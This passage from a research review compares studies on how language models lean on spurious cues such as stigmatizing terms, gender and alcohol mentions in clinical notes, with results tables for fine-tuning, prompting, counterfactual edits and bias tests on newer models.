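| Prompted with guidelines | 0.890 | 0.690 |
| Keyword search | 0.680 | 0.340 |

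The prompted model lost 20 points on the harder notes and the fine-tuned model lost about 7. Harmless uses of the terms in the training notes probably helped the fine-tuned model, because they worked like natural counterfactual examples, with the cue present and the label reversed. But the labels partly followed rules about quotation marks and who was speaking, and the model may have learned these rules rather than how to recognise stigma.

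The researchers also asked each model to explain its false positives, and an addiction specialist reviewed the explanations.

| Outcome of the review | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| The note really was stigmatizing | 10 | 22 |
| The model reversed its answer | 45 | 1 |
| The model was too sensitive or cited something unrelated to substance use | 27 | 152 |
| The explanation was unreadable | 11 | 11 |
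| All false positives | 93 | 186 |

Sethi and colleagues see the fine-tuned model's reversals as a sign of flexibility, but they asked only about false positives, where a reversal is nearly always a correction. A model that changed half its answers at random would have produced much the same result, so they would also need to know how often the fine-tuned model reversed correct answers.

False positives also seem to be the smaller part of the prompted model's errors. A macro-F1 of 0.890 on 11,586 notes implies more than 1,200 errors. If the 186 reviewed cases were all of its false positives, it must have missed about 1,000 stigmatizing notes. Comparing only false positives, as the 2025 study of drug status did, would not have shown these missed notes.

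The researchers tested only the fine-tuned model and the keyword search on outside notes, which came from the University of Wisconsin. The fine-tuned model scored 0.978 on a sample with equal numbers of stigmatizing and non-stigmatizing notes, and 0.759 on all 288,130 notes, of which only 0.72% were stigmatizing. These scores imply that only about one in three of the notes it flagged in the full set was stigmatizing. The Wisconsin labels came from the same term list as the training labels, so the link between term and label was probably similar at both hospitals. The test therefore can't show how the model would perform if that link changed.

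### Combining prompts with fine-tuning

Jullien, Freitas and colleagues (2026) tested prompting and fine-tuning, separately and together, in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Natural Language Inference for Large Language Models*. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a clinical trial report or contradicts it. They tried five prompts on four small models, then fine-tuned each model on 500 worked examples for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer. The macro-F1 scores below cover two of the five prompts and come from a 2025 preprint of the study, *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*.

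| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, fine-tuned | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.545 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.501 | 0.521 | 0.575 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 1.5B) | 0.560 | 0.502 | 0.562 | 0.647 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.589 | 0.542 | 0.680 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.535 | 0.514 | 0.591 | 0.677 |

On average, fine-tuning alone lowered the score by 2 points and chain-of-thought alone raised it by nearly 6. If the two effects simply added up, using both would have gained about 4 points, but the actual gain was 14. The difference is the interaction:

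both − fine-tuning alone − prompt alone + neither = 0.677 − 0.514 − 0.591 + 0.535 = 0.107.

The small models may have made this extra gain mostly by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, rather than because of the prompt. The chain-of-thought training examples contained reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, while the direct examples contained only the answer.

Jullien and colleagues also report that the type of prompt explains up to 44% of the variation in scores that the other factors don't explain. The corresponding figures are 51% for the choice of model and 36% for fine-tuning. The three add up to 131% because each is a share of a different total.

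The benefit of fine-tuning varied by dataset. With chain-of-thought, fine-tuning raised the average score by about 9 points on the original task, 8 on MedNLI (sentence pairs based on MIMIC-III notes) and 2 on matching patients to trials. Step-by-step reasoning may suit the original task better than the tasks where Wu and colleagues found it usually hurt performance, because checking a statement against a trial report often takes several steps and some arithmetic.

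### No test of both defences together

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's reliance on a cue only if the training notes already include exceptions, where the cue appears without its usual label. The results in addiction care suggest that such exceptions can teach a model something a prompt doesn't. If so, adding exceptions through counterfactual edits should help where real ones are rare. The drop in performance from the New York notes to MIMIC-IV shows the risk that a fine-tuned model learns associations that hold in only one hospital or specialty.

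None of the main studies of either defence measures the effects of counterfactual training and causal prompting both separately and together, and such a study may not exist. The large interaction in the trial-report experiment is a reason to run one, because the combined effect can't be predicted by adding the separate effects. Most of the materials are available. Verma and Raithel wrote 355 label-changing edits for essentially the same trial-report task. A researcher could train models with and without these edits, then test each model with a direct prompt and a causal one.

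*CARE* (2026) may be the closest approach. It uses reinforcement learning to reward a model when its answer and its reasoning agree. Adding irrelevant symptoms and other noise to MedQA questions reduced performance by 3.8% with CARE, 13.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 15.3% with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. But CARE trains the reasoning itself and doesn't use pairs of edited texts, so it doesn't separate the two defences.

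### The main studies side by side

Arrows in the table point from the comparator's result to the method's. The last column shows whether the method required knowing the cue in advance.

| Study | Text | Cue | Model and method | Comparator | Measure | Result | Cue known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues (2019) | Film reviews | Words such as "horror" | BERT, human edits | Equal number of unedited reviews | Accuracy on Amazon reviews | 80.0% → 85.1% | No |
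| Wang and Culotta | Film reviews | Any misleading word | Classifier, automatic edits | Original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews | 61.5% → 74.4% | No |
| Feder and colleagues | Hospital notes | Caregiver's style | PubMedBERT, estimated rewrites | Original notes | Precision and recall on outside notes | Up by more than 7 and 8 points | Yes |
| Supranes and colleagues | Posts about symptoms | Symptom words | RoBERTa, label-changing edits | Original posts | Pair accuracy | 0.342 → 0.829 | No |
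| Sakib and colleagues (2025) | Social histories | Alcohol | Llama-70B, chain-of-thought | Three examples | False-positive gap | 36.6 → 27.0 points | No |
| Sakib and colleagues (2025) | Social histories | Alcohol | Llama-8B, fine-tuned | Same model, not fine-tuned | False-positive gap | 35.7 → 20.3 points | No |
| Sakib and colleagues (2026) | Discharge summaries | Gender | Llama-8B, steering | Plain prompt | Flip rate | 25.1% → 21.5% | No |
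| Young and Matthews | Triage cases | Gender and first name | DeepSeek-V3.1, chain-of-thought | Plain prompt | Flip rate | 12.0% → 57.5% | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Medical questions | Gender | DeepSeek-R1 (8B), no defence | Paraphrase | Flip rate | 14.9%, against 14.1% for paraphrases | Yes |
| Matton and colleagues (2026) | Biographies | Gender | Fine-tuned open models, averaging over edits | No edits | AUROC | 0.271 → 0.930 | Yes |
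| Zheng and colleagues | Self-reports and tracker data | None tested | ProMind-LLM, what-if prompt | Ordinary reasoning | F1 on PMData | 0.644 → 0.712 | No |
| Li and colleagues (suicide risk) | Online conversations | None tested | Several agents | Best baseline | Weighted F1 | 0.448 → 0.511 | No |
| Garg and colleagues | Reddit posts | None tested | Logistic regression | Always the largest category | Accuracy | 24% → 50.1% | No |
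| Landi and colleagues | Passages from notes | None tested | Med42-8B, fine-tuned | Med42-70B, prompted | Macro-F1 on outside notes | 0.618 → 0.584 | No |
| Sethi and colleagues | Intensive-care notes | Listed terms | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Same model, prompted | Macro-F1 on notes with a term | 0.690 → 0.896 | No |
| Jullien and colleagues | Trial reports | None tested | Four small models, fine-tuned with chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought alone | Macro-F1 | 0.591 → 0.677 | No |

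A method marked "no" in the last column may still need expertise. Someone who writes label-changing edits must recognise the evidence even if they don't know the cue, and ordinary fine-tuning needs labelled notes.

### Why the results can't be ranked

Model size is one obstacle to comparing training with prompting. In the 2025 study of drug status, the fine-tuned 8B model had a smaller alcohol gap than the 70B model with chain-of-thought. But Sakib and colleagues didn't fine-tune the 70B model or try the chain-of-thought prompt on the 8B model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of size. The comparison of biased language has the same problem.

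The measures also count different things. In the invented hospital, 400 notes mention alcohol, 160 of them about drug users and 240 about other people. Suppose that deleting the mention changes a model's answer from "drug use" to "none" in 30 of these notes. The flip rate is then 7.5%, regardless of which patients the 30 notes describe. If all 30 are about people who don't use drugs, the false-positive rate among drinkers falls by 12.5 percentage points. If all 30 are about drug users, the false-positive rate doesn't change, and the model misses another 19% of the drug users who drink. A score from another hospital would combine these effects with every other difference between the hospitals.

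False-positive rates depend, too, on how readily a model says yes. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a decision. If missing an emergency is r times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the best policy is to refer the patient when

probability of an emergency > 1/(1 + r).

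The threshold is 50% when r is 1 and about 9% when r is 10. Stating r in the prompt generally moved the models' decisions in the intended direction. When the prompt didn't state r, their implicit thresholds varied widely. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all ranked patients by urgency very well, but wrongly referred 12% to 28% of non-emergencies. A difference in false positives between two models may therefore come from their thresholds alone.

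Rewording a prompt can change results as much as the methods under study. When Sakib and colleagues (2026) reworded their prompt without changing the task, the average flip rate for gender fell from 25.1% to 21.2%, a slightly larger drop than steering achieved with the original prompt.

Each study also tests only one or two cues, and results for one may not apply to another. Even "gender" can include separate cues, such as a gender word and a first name. In the triage study, Young and Matthews changed the gender word but kept the first name. Gemini's flips then favoured neither sex, so its bias against women appeared only when the name changed too. DeepSeek still gave the woman the less urgent rating 1.57 times as often as the man.

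Many of the studies use the same patients' records. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which both come from one hospital, supplied data for the studies of drug status, caregiver style, triage and stigmatizing terms, and for the outside test of biased language. Several methods working on MIMIC notes is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of successes at unrelated hospitals.

### Tests on newer models

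No clinical test of reliance on cues seems to include GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4. Yamin and colleagues included some of the stronger models of mid-2026 but didn't measure reliance on cues.

The most relevant test, *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinical experts wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions, such as sickle cell disease, then added up to 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the case included these phrases. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect.

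The consistent direction and the increase with dose make random instability an unlikely explanation. But some edits changed the clinical facts as well as the tone. One pair contrasted the neutral "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" with the stigmatizing "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A doctor could reasonably treat these two patients differently, so the models may have responded partly to the clinical facts.

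Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Setting the models to reason more only partly reduced the effect. Having each model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, even though the prompt defined the three kinds of stigmatizing language. The researchers suggest that such language can influence models even when they can't identify it.

Results for race and sex are more reassuring. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models cases of patients in pain, changing only the patient's stated race and sex or a name that suggested them. The models included small or older commercial ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the larger of the two experiments, none of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings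 differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale, which is too little to matter. The evidence on opioids was less precise, and the smaller experiment couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Earlier work using some of the same cases had found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer models may be less biased, but the older result may also have been partly due to instability. When Yang and colleagues repeated that experiment with harmless edits as a baseline, four of the five significant demographic effects were matched by a significant effect in the baseline.

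Recent models still react to wording in other tests. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgments when given contradictory information, compared with 6% to 15% for three other leading models. The GPT-5 figure represents only nine cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) is better controlled because it compares only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the edit. On one triage question, an uncertain tone lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, from 96.0% to 86.6%.

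More reasoning doesn't reliably help newer models either. In one set of results from *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), a Claude model's agreement with the reference triage ratings was 0.346 with a plain prompt and 0.289 with reasoning switched on, though the margins of error overlap.

Some of the older findings should carry over to stronger models. A correlation in the training notes can mislead any model that learns from them, and a flip rate needs a baseline however strong the model is. Results for small open models also remain relevant to hospitals that run such models on their own computers to protect privacy or save money. Errors caused by limited ability, such as unreadable answers or badly edited cases, will probably become rarer.

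The error rates are much less likely to carry over. In the pain study, the same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Young and Matthews therefore recommend testing each configuration a hospital plans to use, because even the same model can behave differently with reasoning on or off.
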